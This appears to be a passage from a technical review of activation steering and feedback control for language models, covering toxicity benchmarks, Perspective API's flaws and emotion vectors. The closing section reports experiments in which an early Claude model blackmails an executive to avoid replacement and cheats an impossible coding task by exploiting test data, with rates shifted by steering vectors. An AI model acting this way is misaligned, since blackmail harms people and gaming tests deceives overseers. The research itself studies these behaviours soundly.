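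Despite the paper's title, PID steering does not use feedback while the model writes. The errors are averages over training texts, so a program can compute all the vectors in advance and add the same ones to every new text. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (Skifstad, Yang and Chou, 2026) therefore called the method effectively open-loop, meaning control without feedback. PID steering is better understood as a way to design fixed vectors that accounts for how each layer changes the effect of the previous ones.

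### Planning across layers

Skifstad and colleagues instead use a controller that measures the activation at every layer while the model runs and accounts for how later layers will change each intervention. If a later layer doubles any change it receives, a push of 1 before that layer has the same effect as a push of 2 after it, so the controller can intervene less.

Their method, Activation-LQR, uses the linear quadratic regulator, a standard tool from around 1960 for systems that are linear or nearly so. Let $g_k$ be the gap between the activation at layer $k$ and its target, and let $T$ be the last layer. The regulator chooses the inputs $u_k$ that minimise the cost

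$$J = \sum_{k=1}^{T} g_k^\top Q_k\,g_k \;+\; \sum_{k=1}^{T-1} u_k^\top R_k\,u_k, \qquad \text{where } g_{k+1} \approx A_k\,g_k + u_k.$$

The matrices $Q_k$ set the penalty for missing the target at each layer, and the matrices $R_k$ set the penalty for intervening. The matrix $A_k$ describes how a small change to the activation passes through layer $k$.

Suppose the vectors are single numbers and one layer would pass on a gap of 2 unchanged. An input $u$ leaves a gap of $2+u$, and the controller chooses the $u$ that minimizes $Q(2+u)^2 + Ru^2$. If $Q$ and $R$ are both 1, the best input is −1, which halves the gap. If $R$ is reduced to 1/4, the best input is −1.6, which leaves a gap of 0.4. With several layers, a program works backwards from the last one, so the input at each layer takes into account what later layers will do to it.

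The target is a number, not a whole activation vector. The sensor takes the usual steering direction $v_k$, scaled to length 1, and measures how far the activation extends along it. The input is then

$$u_k = (\beta_k^* - v_k^\top z_k)\,K_k v_k,$$

where $z_k$ is the activation, $\beta_k^*$ the target strength and $K_k$ the matrix that the regulator computes. If the target is 6, an activation at 4 gets four times the push of one at 5.5, and an activation at 7 gets pushed back. A fixed vector would push all three equally. But this is still proportional control with no integral term, so a constant disturbance can leave a permanent error.

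#### Are the layers linear enough?

The method computes $K_k$ once and reuses it for every text. This works only if $A_k$ is about the same at every activation. In an exactly linear layer, $A_k$ would be identical everywhere.

To test this, Skifstad and colleagues computed $A_k$ at 50 different activations in each layer of Gemma-2-2B and compared them in pairs. Their similarity score runs from 0 to 1 and covers only the few directions in which the layer amplifies changes most. For unrelated prompts, the score reached about 0.8 in early and late layers but was lower in between. Even for prompts about the same concept, clouds, it was only about 0.5 in the middle layers. The approximation is therefore weakest in the middle layers, where developers usually steer.

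A controller that measures the activation at every layer can correct some of the resulting error. Skifstad and colleagues derived a bound on how far the activation can stray from its planned path, which depends on each layer's curvature. The bound held in ten test runs. But they estimated the curvature from sampled runs, so the activation could stray beyond the bound if a text moves it into a region where a layer curves more sharply than in those samples.

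#### Results

They then compared several controllers on toxic prompts, with five runs of 1,000 prompts each. The table gives the percentage of toxic continuations.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 4.16 | 5.14 | 3.26 |
| Proportional, vectors computed in advance | 0.50 | 0.72 | 3.64 |
| PID, vectors computed in advance | 0.86 | 0.70 | 3.52 |
| PID, measured while the model runs | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
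| Activation-LQR | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

The advantage that Nguyen and colleagues reported for PID over proportional steering did not replicate. On Qwen-2.5-14B, neither method reduced toxicity, while a version of PID that takes measurements at run time reduced it by about four fifths. This is the best evidence here that real feedback helps, although the two versions of PID also define their targets differently.

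A fixed vector can match these reductions if it is strong enough, but it does more damage. On Qwen-2.5-14B, activation addition reduced toxicity to 0.16% but also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 79.4% to 61.2%. With Activation-LQR, the score was 78.5%. Steering only as much as needed apparently spares most of the activations that a strong fixed vector would disturb.

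Activation-LQR had drawbacks too. Perplexity rose by 37% for Gemma-2-2B and by 24% for Llama-3-8B, which is more than the "minimal increases" that Skifstad and colleagues describe. They also tested whether models answered misleading questions truthfully, multiplying the share of true answers by the share of informative ones. This score rose from 53% to 76% for Qwen-2.5-14B and from 55% to 85% for the 32-billion-weight version, but both models lost about seven points on MMLU.

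The regulator also plans only within the pass that produces one token, so it doesn't account for how that token will affect the rest of the text. Amo Alonso and Pavone describe a system, Manta-LM, that learns to plan over the whole remaining text. Its final error was roughly a tenth of that of ordinary token-by-token decoding, but it needs a model trained for the purpose, whereas the regulator works with an existing one.

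### Staying inside an allowed region

To prevent harmful text, a controller only needs to keep the toxicity score below a limit, not at an exact value, and can otherwise leave the model alone. Cheng and Amo Alonso (2024) built a controller on this principle in *LiSeCo*.

At each layer they train a linear probe, a simple classifier that estimates the attribute from the activation. The user sets an allowed range for the probe's score. If the score is inside the range, the controller does nothing. If it is above the upper limit $s_{\max}$, the controller makes the smallest change that brings it back:

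$$u = \frac{s_{\max} - w^\top x}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w,$$

where $x$ is the activation and $w$ holds the probe's weights. (The full method also converts scores to probabilities.) Suppose $w = (2,1)$ and the limit is 5. The activation $(3,4)$ scores 10, so the change is $-5/5$ times $(2,1)$, or $(-2,-1)$. The new activation $(1,3)$ scores exactly 5. No smaller change would do, because this one goes straight to the boundary.

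Cheng and Amo Alonso originally wanted to minimize the total change over all layers. Because the layers are nonlinear, there is no convenient formula for the solution, so they minimize the change at each layer separately. Their controller therefore can't make a small early change to avoid a large later one, as the regulator can.

The paper describes the result as control with a guarantee, since the activation always ends up in the allowed region. But the guarantee holds by construction, because the formula moves the activation until the probe's score is acceptable. In tests on Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B, the probe scores fell inside every requested range, as expected.

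The text followed less closely. A lower limit reliably gave fewer toxic or negative texts, but even the most extreme settings did not eliminate them. The range of results was wider for sentiment than for toxicity. Only switching the output from English to Spanish worked almost completely, probably because the probes could identify language from the activations with nearly 100% accuracy, compared with about 90% for toxicity and 80% for sentiment.

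The guarantee extends to the text only if the probe is right about every activation the model can reach, and Cheng and Amo Alonso acknowledge that this rarely holds. Steering makes the problem worse because the probe was trained only on activations from ordinary texts, and Mishra and colleagues' theorem implies that a steered activation almost surely matches none that a prompt can produce. The controller therefore relies on the probe for activations on which nobody has tested it.

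Unfamiliar prompts cause a similar problem. The probes were trained on news, travel guides and books. The table shows how confidently a separate classifier identified the output as Spanish when the probes were applied to other kinds of English text.

| Prompts | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like the training data | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Poems | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| European Parliament debates | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
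| Computer code | 0.89 | 0.29 | 0.93 |

When steered toward Spanish, Gemma-2-2B often wrote in French or Portuguese. Its probes had apparently learned to detect Romance languages more than Spanish specifically, so an activation could score as Spanish on the probes without producing Spanish text. The controller also worked less well when the prompt already had the unwanted attribute, so Cheng and Amo Alonso recommend it for preventing such attributes rather than for correcting text that already has them.

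### Barrier functions

The smallest correction leaves the activation exactly on the boundary, where a slight error can push it out again. A barrier function makes the controller react earlier. It assigns each state $h$ a number $b(h)$ that is positive inside the safe region, zero at its edge and negative outside. The controller must then keep

$$\frac{db}{dt} \ge -\alpha\,b(h),$$

which means that the state may approach the edge only at a speed proportional to its remaining distance. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a state with $b = 2$ may lose at most 1 per unit of time, and a state with $b = 0.2$ at most 0.1. At the edge it may not lose anything, so a state that starts inside never leaves. Miyaoka and Inoue used barrier functions in a safety filter for language models in *CBF-LLM* (2024).

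#### Barriers learned from examples

In *Barrier Steering*, Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026) train neural networks to act as barrier functions, using activations from responses that people or classifiers have labelled safe or unsafe. They learn the safe region from examples because nobody can write down which activations lead to harmful text, whereas an engineer can define an aircraft's safe region as a range of heights and speeds. The learned boundary can curve, unlike that of a linear probe.

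BarrierSteer treats successive tokens as time steps and the change in activation from one token to the next as a movement. If the new activation is outside the safe region, BarrierSteer replaces the movement with the closest one that satisfies the barrier condition. When there are one or two barriers, a formula gives this replacement directly. When there are more, for example because categories such as violence and privacy each have their own barrier, BarrierSteer first merges them into a single smooth function that is positive only where all of them are.

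In tests on four model families and ten kinds of attack, BarrierSteer substantially reduced the attacks' success while preserving scores on knowledge and arithmetic tests. Its steering step ran 58 to 79 times faster than that of SaP, an earlier method that searches for a safe activation by gradient descent each time.

Tran and colleagues say their guarantee holds only if the barriers have captured the intended safety property, which is a large assumption. In the training data, every token of an unsafe response counts as unsafe, even in a harmless opening sentence, so the barrier partly learns to predict where a text is heading, and it can be wrong. The barrier condition also uses the slope of the barrier at a single point, which is accurate only for small movements, and activations may change a lot from one token to the next. If a text is already outside the safe region, the condition requires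 only that it move back towards the edge.

#### Keeping a margin

A state that satisfies the barrier condition can still get arbitrarily close to the edge. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, added a minimum distance. Let $h$ now stand for the clearance, which is how far a classifier's toxicity score is below the permitted limit, and let $\varepsilon$ be the smallest clearance allowed. They use a barrier Lyapunov function, which grows without limit as the clearance approaches $\varepsilon$:

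$$V(h) = \ln\frac{h}{h-\varepsilon}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $V$ is 0.41 at a clearance of 0.3 and 2.4 at a clearance of 0.11. The controller has to reduce $V$ whenever the clearance is below a chosen target, so it must push away from the edge before the clearance falls to the minimum.

The proof applies to an idealised transformer in which depth is continuous time and each token is a point on an ellipsoid. The controller changes only the first token, but the classifier scores only the last one, so the input can't change the clearance directly, only how fast it rises or falls. In the same way, the input to the object on a line in the first section changed its velocity but not its position. The proof therefore also requires that the clearance isn't falling too fast at the start. Where the classifier's score is flat, the required input can grow without limit.

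Singh and colleagues simulated a model with two tokens, each a point on a circle, and compared their filter with an ordinary barrier filter in 150 runs. The median of each run's smallest clearance was 0.34 with their filter and 0.08 with the ordinary one. No run crossed the toxicity limit under either filter. In two runs with the new filter, the clearance fell below the minimum of 0.1, which should be impossible under the theorem. This is probably because the theorem assumes a controller that adjusts continuously, while a computer adjusts in steps.

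The extra clearance required about 56 times as much control effort (24.2 compared with 0.43). When an adversary disturbed the input by up to 0.1, 18% of runs crossed the toxicity limit, compared with 55% under the ordinary filter. When the disturbance could reach 0.2, the figures were 65% and 78%, so the gap shrank from 37 percentage points to 13.

Singh and colleagues state that "nothing is claimed for deployed language models". A real model has separate layers, rounds its numbers and picks tokens at random, and their equations include none of these features. Even within the idealised model, the theorem limits only the classifier's score, not the toxicity of the text.

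### What feedback costs

Like fixed steering vectors, these controllers need access to the model's activations, but the measurements take little compute. A linear probe or a steering direction needs only one multiplication per coordinate at each layer, and Cheng and Amo Alonso report a negligible delay.

Most of the work happens before the model generates text. Cheng and Amo Alonso trained their toxicity and sentiment probes on 24,000 labelled texts, though far fewer would have been enough, and training took about two minutes per layer. The regulator needs no training, but its users must compute how each layer responds to small changes and set the penalties for error and intervention by trial. The time needed to calculate its gains on a CPU grows with the cube of the activation's length, so doubling the length makes the calculation take eight times as long.

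Sensor flaws also matter more with a feedback controller than with a fixed vector, which pushes in one direction without using a sensor. The controller adjusts until the reading is right, so it cannot detect the error when the reading is right but the text is wrong, as happened with Gemma-2-2B's French and Portuguese.

Controllers can also interfere with each other when developers combine them. Amo Alonso and Pavone point out that designers have built and tested controllers one axis at a time, so a controller that acts across layers does not account for another that chooses tokens or rewrites prompts. If a user asks for a blunt reply while an inner controller keeps the text within a polite range, each correction works against the other. Engineers coordinate nested controllers in factories and aircraft by having the slow outer one set the target for the fast inner one. According to Amo Alonso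 and Pavone, nobody has yet done this for language models.

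## Toxicity: how far it was reduced and at what cost

Language models learn insults and slurs from web text and sometimes produce them after harmless prompts. Reducing this toxicity became the standard test for steering methods, largely because it was easy to measure. In 2017 Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched Perspective, a free online classifier that returns a toxicity score in about a tenth of a second. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 papers that use or study it, including 61 that use it to evaluate language models. They argue that researchers kept choosing it because it had become the common point of reference, not because anyone had shown it to be the most valid measure.

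### The test and its two measures

Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) built *RealToxicityPrompts*, the test that most later work adopted. They took 100,000 sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, with 25,000 from each quarter of the range of Perspective's toxicity scores. They cut each sentence in half and used the first half, about 12 tokens long on average, as the prompt. About 22,000 of the prompts are toxic by Perspective's score. The rest are used to measure how often a model produces toxic text from a non-toxic prompt.

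Perspective counts a comment as toxic if its rudeness, disrespect or unreasonableness would probably drive others out of the conversation. Its score, from 0 to 1, measures how likely a text is to be toxic, so a text that scores 0.9 is not necessarily more offensive than one that scores 0.6.

The model writes 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt. The expected maximum toxicity is the highest score among the 25, averaged over all prompts. The toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scores 0.5 or more. Here is an example with two prompts, four continuations each and invented scores:

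| Prompt | Scores of the continuations | Highest score | Any at 0.5 or above? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.7 | 0.7 | Yes |
| Second | 0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.3 | No |

The expected maximum toxicity is 0.5 and the toxicity probability is also 0.5, although only one of the eight continuations is toxic.

Both measures describe the worst of many attempts, so they depend on the number of attempts. If every continuation has the same chance $q$ of being toxic, the toxicity probability over 25 continuations is $1-(1-q)^{25}$. With $q$ at 2.6%, this gives 0.48, the smallest GPT-2's score on harmless prompts. These figures are therefore not comparable with the percentages in the previous section, which are shares of single continuations. *GLaM* (2021), a Google paper that reports toxicity scores for a large model, notes that even one toxic suggestion in 100 would be a serious problem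 in a product. That rate corresponds to a toxicity probability of 0.22.

Gehman and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-3 and CTRL, and found toxicity scores between 0.44 and 0.60 on harmless prompts. The lowest score came from CTRL with its Wikipedia code. Banning a list of swearwords and slurs reduced GPT-2's score only from 0.48 to 0.43, so most of the toxicity did not depend on those words.

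### Results for PPLM, GeDi and DExperts

In 2021, Liu and colleagues compared the three methods on GPT-2 Large, a model from 2019. They used 10,000 harmless prompts, but only 1,000 for PPLM because it takes more computation. They measured diversity as the number of distinct three-word sequences divided by the length of the text.

| Method | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Diversity |
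|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.527 | 0.520 | 25.5 | 0.85 |
| PPLM | 0.520 | 0.518 | 32.6 | 0.86 |
| Further training on harmless text | 0.428 | 0.360 | 31.2 | 0.84 |
| GeDi | 0.363 | 0.217 | 60.0 | 0.83 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 0.352 | 0.191 | 52.0 | 0.73 |
| DExperts | 0.314 | 0.128 | 32.4 | 0.84 |

DExperts reduced the toxicity probability by three quarters with a moderate loss of fluency. GeDi reduced it by more than half, but perplexity more than doubled. The anti-expert alone worked well here, though it had failed to turn negative openings positive. Avoiding toxicity only requires steering away from one kind of text, and almost any other text is acceptable. DExperts was about as effective as GeDi even when its expert and anti-expert were trained on only about 650 toxic comments and a matching amount of harmless ones.

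PPLM's poor result contradicts the earlier one by Gehman and colleagues, who found it the best method they tested. In their experiment, it reduced the toxicity probability on harmless prompts from 0.48 to 0.17. But PPLM took 14 seconds per continuation, compared with 0.2 for plain GPT-2, so they sampled only ten continuations per prompt for PPLM and 25 for everything else. With $q$ at 2.6%, going from 25 continuations to ten would by itself lower the score from 0.48 to 0.23. The effect is smaller for real prompts, because some are much riskier than others, but it still made PPLM's score look better.

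People's ratings of GeDi also conflict. Krause and colleagues had people rate 100 texts per model, and GeDi lowered average toxicity from 1.45 to 1.17 on a scale from 1 to 3 while linguistic quality rose slightly. *Fine-Grained Detoxification via Instance-Level Prefixes for Large Language Models* (2024) later found that GeDi reduced toxicity well but made texts less fluent and less coherent with the prompt. One likely reason is that Krause and colleagues always took the most probable token, which suits GeDi's strong reweighting better than random sampling does. Their raters also scored quality in general, which can be high even when a text ignores its prompt.

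Raters compared single continuations from DExperts and GPT-2. They judged the DExperts text less toxic 10% more often than they judged it more toxic, and found the two equally fluent. This effect is much smaller than the fall in toxicity probability from 0.520 to 0.128, but the measures differ. Most single continuations would be harmless with or without steering, whereas the toxicity probability depends on the worst of 25.

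### What human readers thought of the scores

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) tested whether such gains were real. They trained a model with 1.4 billion weights and reduced its toxicity in three ways. First, they removed training documents that Perspective scored above a threshold. The strictest threshold left 22% of the documents. Second, they had the model write up to four drafts and return the first one that a separate classifier rated almost certainly harmless, or the least toxic if none qualified. Third, they used PPLM. The table gives the toxicity probability.

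| Method | After harmless prompts | After toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.44 | 0.87 |
| PPLM | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| Strictest training filter | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| Choosing among four drafts | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.08 |

The simplest method, choosing among drafts, was by far the most effective on its own. Welbl and colleagues then had annotators rate 300 continuations for each setting, with at least three ratings each. On average, the human toxicity ratings fell along with Perspective's scores, so the methods did make the text less toxic.

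After detoxification, however, a high Perspective score was a much less reliable sign of toxicity. Among continuations that scored above 0.75, annotators found far fewer toxic ones than before, and after the strongest interventions most were false positives. In the model with the strictest training filter, 30.2% of the continuations that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

Some of this would happen even if the classifier judged each text as well as before. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw adjusts the scores to a collection in which half the texts are toxic. There, a text that scores 0.9 has a 90% probability of being toxic. By Bayes' rule, that probability falls to 32% if only 5% of the texts are toxic, and to 8% if only 1% are. As a method removes more toxic text, a high score becomes weaker evidence of toxicity, and more of any further reduction comes from removing harmless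 text. Welbl and colleagues therefore doubted that lowering the scores further would bring improvements that readers would notice.

Human judgement is not a perfect standard either, since the annotators' agreement was 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But Perspective also seems to do worse on machine-written text, which it was not built for. When Gehman and colleagues rated texts themselves, their judgements correlated with Perspective's scores at 0.83 for 100 human-written documents and 0.65 for 100 texts from GPT-2.

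### Text by and about minorities

If a classifier mistakes harmless mentions of gay people for toxicity, a model steered by it will learn to avoid them. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, measured this effect on GPT-2 Medium. They tested PPLM, GeDi, further training on harmless text, and picking the least toxic of ten drafts. For the first three methods, they measured how well the steered model predicted three sets of harmless tweets, which were tweets in African-American English, equivalents in White-aligned English, and tweets that mentioned minorities with words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

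All three methods made the model worse at predicting every kind of tweet, but the effect was larger for some kinds than for others. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on tweets in White-aligned English and by 4.3 on tweets that mentioned minorities. Without steering, perplexity was about three times as high for African-American English as for White-aligned English. As Xu and colleagues raised GeDi's strength, this ratio rose to almost 400.

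In a separate test, crowdworkers compared steered and unsteered continuations of 100 half-tweets, 50 in African-American English and 50 in White-aligned English. Every method reduced toxicity, but quality fell more for African-American English. The steered models tended to change the subject, and raters preferred GeDi's text for staying on topic half as often with African-American English prompts as with White-aligned ones.

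Xu and colleagues traced the problem to the training labels. Crowdworkers who don't know African-American English often mistake it for abuse, and many toxic comments attack minorities, so words for them appear disproportionately often in toxic examples. They also acknowledged that part of the loss in quality arose because the methods were trained on online comments but applied to tweets. This mismatch explains why quality fell for all the tweets, but not why it fell much more for some than for others.

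Welbl and colleagues found the same pattern in a larger model. They tested it on Wikipedia sentences about different groups, taken from the dataset by Dhamala and colleagues, and measured the loss, which is the average negative log-probability per token (perplexity is $e$ to the power of the loss). Before filtering, the model predicted text about female and male actors equally well. After filtering, it was worse on both, and its loss rose more on text about female actors. Of the ethnic categories, text about Hispanic Americans had been the easiest to predict, and its loss increased the most.

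The strictest filter also made the model perform worse in general. Accuracy on LAMBADA fell from 50.1% to 34.9%, and the model's loss was roughly that of an unfiltered model a third of its size. However, raters saw little difference in grammar, clarity or consistency with the prompt.

A filter can also do harm that barely changes the loss. Welbl and colleagues proved that if a filter on finished texts accepts each text with a probability of at least $\epsilon$, it raises the loss on a text of $n$ tokens by at most $-\ln(\epsilon)/n$. A filter that discarded 99% of texts about women would therefore add at most 0.046 to the loss on a 100-token text, which is easy to overlook. By comparison, the strictest training filter added 0.17 even on the least toxic documents.

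Classifier scores can also exaggerate differences between groups. With the strictest training filter, the toxicity probability was still 0.22 after prompts in African-American English and 0.14 after prompts in White-aligned English. Human raters found average toxicity of 0.02 and 0.04, with margins of error too wide to distinguish the two. Welbl and colleagues thought a less biased classifier might avoid the trade-off between safety and coverage. Xu and colleagues recommended better labels and training methods that correct for bias, though they described the existing methods as far from perfect.

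### Satisfying the classifier without satisfying readers

In control theory terms, Perspective is the readout. A controller can lower the Perspective score by making text less offensive or by avoiding harmless words that the classifier penalises, and the score alone is not enough to tell which happened. The same problem limits formal guarantees such as that of Singh and colleagues, which covers only a classifier's score.

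The problem is worse when the same classifier is used both to guide the model and to score it. Hartmann and colleagues describe a loop in which the errors become invisible, because a model that has inherited the classifier's biases scores well on it. They mistakenly include DExperts among the methods that learned from Perspective's scores. Liu and colleagues trained its expert and anti-expert on comments that people had labelled. They used Perspective's scores to evaluate every method in their comparison and to select harmless text for the further-training method.

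Welbl and colleagues used a second classifier to choose among drafts, which is a sensible precaution, but it may still share errors with the first. That second classifier, DExperts and the methods in Xu and colleagues' study all learned from the same collection of online comments, released by Jigsaw. Human ratings of the finished text are a better check if they cover quality and different dialects as well as toxicity.

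### Recent steering methods

By 2026, the best feedback controllers had reduced the share of toxic continuations to below 0.2% on three models, so recent work has concentrated on side effects. *GAPS* (2026) aims to steer only when the text so far is toxic, and decides how far to intervene on each coordinate of the activation separately. Earlier methods that made this decision once per token preserved fluency better than constant steering at the same level of toxicity. With the finer control, Gemma-3 4B also kept substantially more of its score on MMLU, a test of knowledge. On Qwen-3 1.7B, however, all the methods did about equally well on MMLU over most of the range.

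*Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (2026) changes the vectors that represent the prompt's tokens. It estimates which small change would most reduce the output's toxicity score and moves the vectors in that direction, without a steering vector or any training. Because the method relies directly on the score, errors in the scorer can move the vectors in the wrong direction.

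*Right Token, Right Time* (2026) uses a prompted model as its baseline, which is stricter than using an unsteered one. It tested prompts ranging from a single sentence forbidding toxic content to a list of strict rules, and kept the one with the lowest toxicity that still gave coherent text. This is a fairer test for current models, which have learned to follow instructions. The early studies had little reason to include such a prompt because they used GPT-2, which had not learned to do this.

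### The end of Perspective

Comparisons across years are unreliable because Jigsaw repeatedly retrained Perspective, often without announcing it. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored the RealToxicityPrompts dataset in February 2023. The number of toxic prompts had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676, a drop of 46% (the paper gives 49%). They also rescored the outputs of 37 models in HELM, a public benchmark then less than a year old, and one OpenAI model rose from 35th to 23rd place without any change to its text.

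Scores for detoxification methods changed as well. The expected maximum toxicity of one method published months earlier fell from 33.2% to 23.6% when the same texts were rescored, a drop about as large as the improvement from further training in Liu and colleagues' comparison. A new method could therefore appear to beat an old one just because its developers scored it later. Pozzobon and colleagues recommended rescoring all texts at the same time, and *Goodtriever* (2023) did so when it compared its method with PPLM, GeDi and DExperts.

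Perspective API will close on 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and after that nobody will be able to use it to rescore old text or score new text. Hartmann and colleagues have published its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, so researchers will still be able to compare new classifiers with it.

Companies relied on Perspective too. In Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023), Jigsaw's Lucy Vasserman said that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had used it to evaluate their models and to remove harmful training data. But it is poorly suited to current chat models. It scores only the first 501 characters, which covers a 20-token continuation but not a long reply. It also doesn't take the conversation into account, and it would probably give polite instructions for committing a crime a low toxicity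 score.

No single measure has replaced it. Some researchers now count how often attacks get a model to comply with harmful requests, as Tran and colleagues did for BarrierSteer. Others use guard models such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, language models that judge a text against a written policy. OpenAI offers a free classifier with thirteen fixed categories, and the non-profit MLCommons maintains AILuminate, a public safety benchmark with numbered versions.

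Hartmann and colleagues warn that some of these alternatives share Perspective's faults. OpenAI can change the model behind its classifier without changing the name customers use, and a guard model's definition of harm depends on whoever wrote the policy. For new studies, they recommend human labels where possible, and otherwise open, calibrated classifiers with fixed versions.

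## Formality, style, sentiment and emotion

Most toxicity studies used the same classifier, so their results were roughly comparable. Formality, sentiment and emotion have no common measure, so researchers choose their own scorers, and a method that works by one scorer may fail by another.

### How researchers score style

Formality can be measured in at least two ways. Rao and Tetreault (2018) collected informal sentences from a question-and-answer website and had people rewrite them formally. A classifier trained on such pairs learns whatever separates the two versions, which may include spelling and punctuation as well as wording. Chang and colleagues instead used a 1999 formula based only on the mix of parts of speech. Nouns raise the score and pronouns lower it, so a message full of slang nouns can count as formal.

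Sentiment labels are easier to get because reviews come with ratings. However, a classifier trained on film reviews may do badly on other kinds of text.

Researchers don't agree on how to categorize emotions. Many datasets use the psychologist Paul Ekman's six basic emotions (anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise). *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues, 2026) points out that Ekman derived them from facial expressions, and that little is known about how people perceive these emotions in text.

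The choice of scorer can also favour one method over another. *Style Control for Schema-Guided Natural Language Generation* (Tsai, Oraby and colleagues, 2021) compared three ways of controlling a small GPT-2 model that wrote replies for a booking assistant. Each reply had to state certain facts, such as a restaurant's name and city. Control codes worked best for styles that depend on particular words, such as the use of "I". For more complex styles such as formality, sentiment and empathy, using a classifier to reweight candidates for the next token worked best overall. But the same classifiers also scored the results, which favours methods that use them directly for steering. Tsai and colleagues also had people judge the replies.

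Their best method scored each candidate word without the text before it. When the classifier scored the whole text, the adjustment was usually too weak to produce the style. This is probably because the classifier averaged over all tokens, so one more word barely changed its score.

Yang and Klein's FUDGE avoids this problem by training its classifier on unfinished texts. Yang and Klein translated informal Spanish conversations into English, using a classifier trained on Rao and Tetreault's pairs to favour formal wording. The translations became somewhat more formal without losing accuracy. Translating first and then rewriting formally gave much more formal text, but it strayed far from the reference translations.

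### Steering emotion

Early systems for controlling emotion needed a specially trained model. Affect-LM (2017) gave a recurrent language model two extra inputs, an emotion category and its strength. The Emotional Chatting Machine (2018) learned to answer the same message with different emotions, such as happiness or anger. Steering vectors could later add an emotion to the output of an existing model.

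Diallo and colleagues tested whether readers notice the difference. They used GoEmotions, a collection of labelled Reddit comments, to compute a steering vector for each emotion in a version of Llama 3 8B, contrasting that emotion with the other categories. They then steered the model's answers to 19 prompts at eight strengths, and 190 people rated the texts for each emotion on a scale from 0 to 7. The table gives the average rating for the target emotion.

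| Target emotion | Labelled comments | No steering | Strongest steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joy | 19,440 | 2.57 | 3.83 |
| Surprise | 5,839 | 1.47 | 1.18 |
| Anger | 5,682 | 0.91 | 3.10 |
| Sadness | 3,622 | 1.35 | 3.54 |
| Disgust | 881 | 0.75 | 4.86 |
| Fear | 814 | 0.85 | 4.80 |

Steering worked for every emotion except surprise. The two smallest sets of comments gave the largest gains, so a lack of examples does not explain that failure. Joy peaked at 4.63 and fell at the highest steering strength.

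The strongest steering also made texts harder to understand. Diallo and colleagues recommend a strength of about 0.15 rather than the maximum of 0.35, so a user could not get the gains in the last column without losing clarity.

The ratings also showed a weakness in automatic scoring. When the researchers steered toward anger, an emotion classifier's anger score rose only from about 0.05 to 0.2, while its disgust score rose from 0.2 to just over 0.5. Readers did perceive more anger, but someone relying on the classifier would have concluded that the steering mostly produced disgust.

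In *Controllable Affective Generation via Latent Vector Steering* (2026), GPT-4o scored the emotion in text from three models on a scale of 0 to 100, and the scores rose with steering strength for eight emotions. But any large enough change to the activations, in any direction, will alter the text. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) therefore describes a stricter test for Qwen models, which compares removing the emotion-related part of the activations with removing random parts of the same size.

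### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) studied how such vectors affect a model's decisions as well as its tone. They began with 171 emotion words, from "happy" to "brooding". For each word, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 12 stories on each of 100 topics, about 205,000 in all. The stories had to convey the emotion without naming it.

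The researchers ran the stories back through the model and averaged its activations for each emotion from the 50th token of each story onward, by which point the emotion should be apparent. They then subtracted the average over all emotions from each result to get one vector per emotion word. Finally, they removed from these vectors the directions along which activations varied most in emotionally neutral dialogues, because those directions probably reflected something other than emotion.

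The vectors responded to meaning and not just to emotional words. When a user reported taking a painkiller, changing only the dose from a safe to a dangerous one increased the activation of the "afraid" vector. The main differences among the vectors also resembled those that psychologists find among human emotions. The largest separated pleasant from unpleasant emotions, and the next largest roughly separated intense from quiet ones.

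Adding a vector changed the model's wording as expected. For the prompt "He feels", the unsteered model's completion described someone "frustrated and defeated", while the completion with the "happy" vector described someone "absolutely elated and joyful". The effect was weaker when the model was asked how it felt itself, and its replies more often expressed uncertainty about whether it felt anything.

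#### Effects on behaviour

In one test, the model played an email assistant that learned it would soon be replaced and that the executive in charge was having an affair. The researchers counted how often it used the affair for blackmail. They tested an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the released version recognised the test too often and never used blackmail. In another test, the model had to write a function that summed a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. It could pass only by exploiting a pattern in the test data. The table gives the rates when the researchers subtracted or added a vector at 5% of the typical size of an activation.

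| Behaviour | Vector | Subtracted | No steering | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail | Desperate | 0% | 22% | 72% |
| Blackmail | Calm | 66% | 22% | 0% |
| Cheating on the coding task | Desperate | 0% | 30% | 100% |
| Cheating on the coding task | Calm | 100% | 30% | 0% |

These are large effects for such small interventions. The coding result also held across a set of seven impossible tasks, where going from strongly subtracting "desperate" to strongly adding it raised the rate of cheating from about 5% to 70%.

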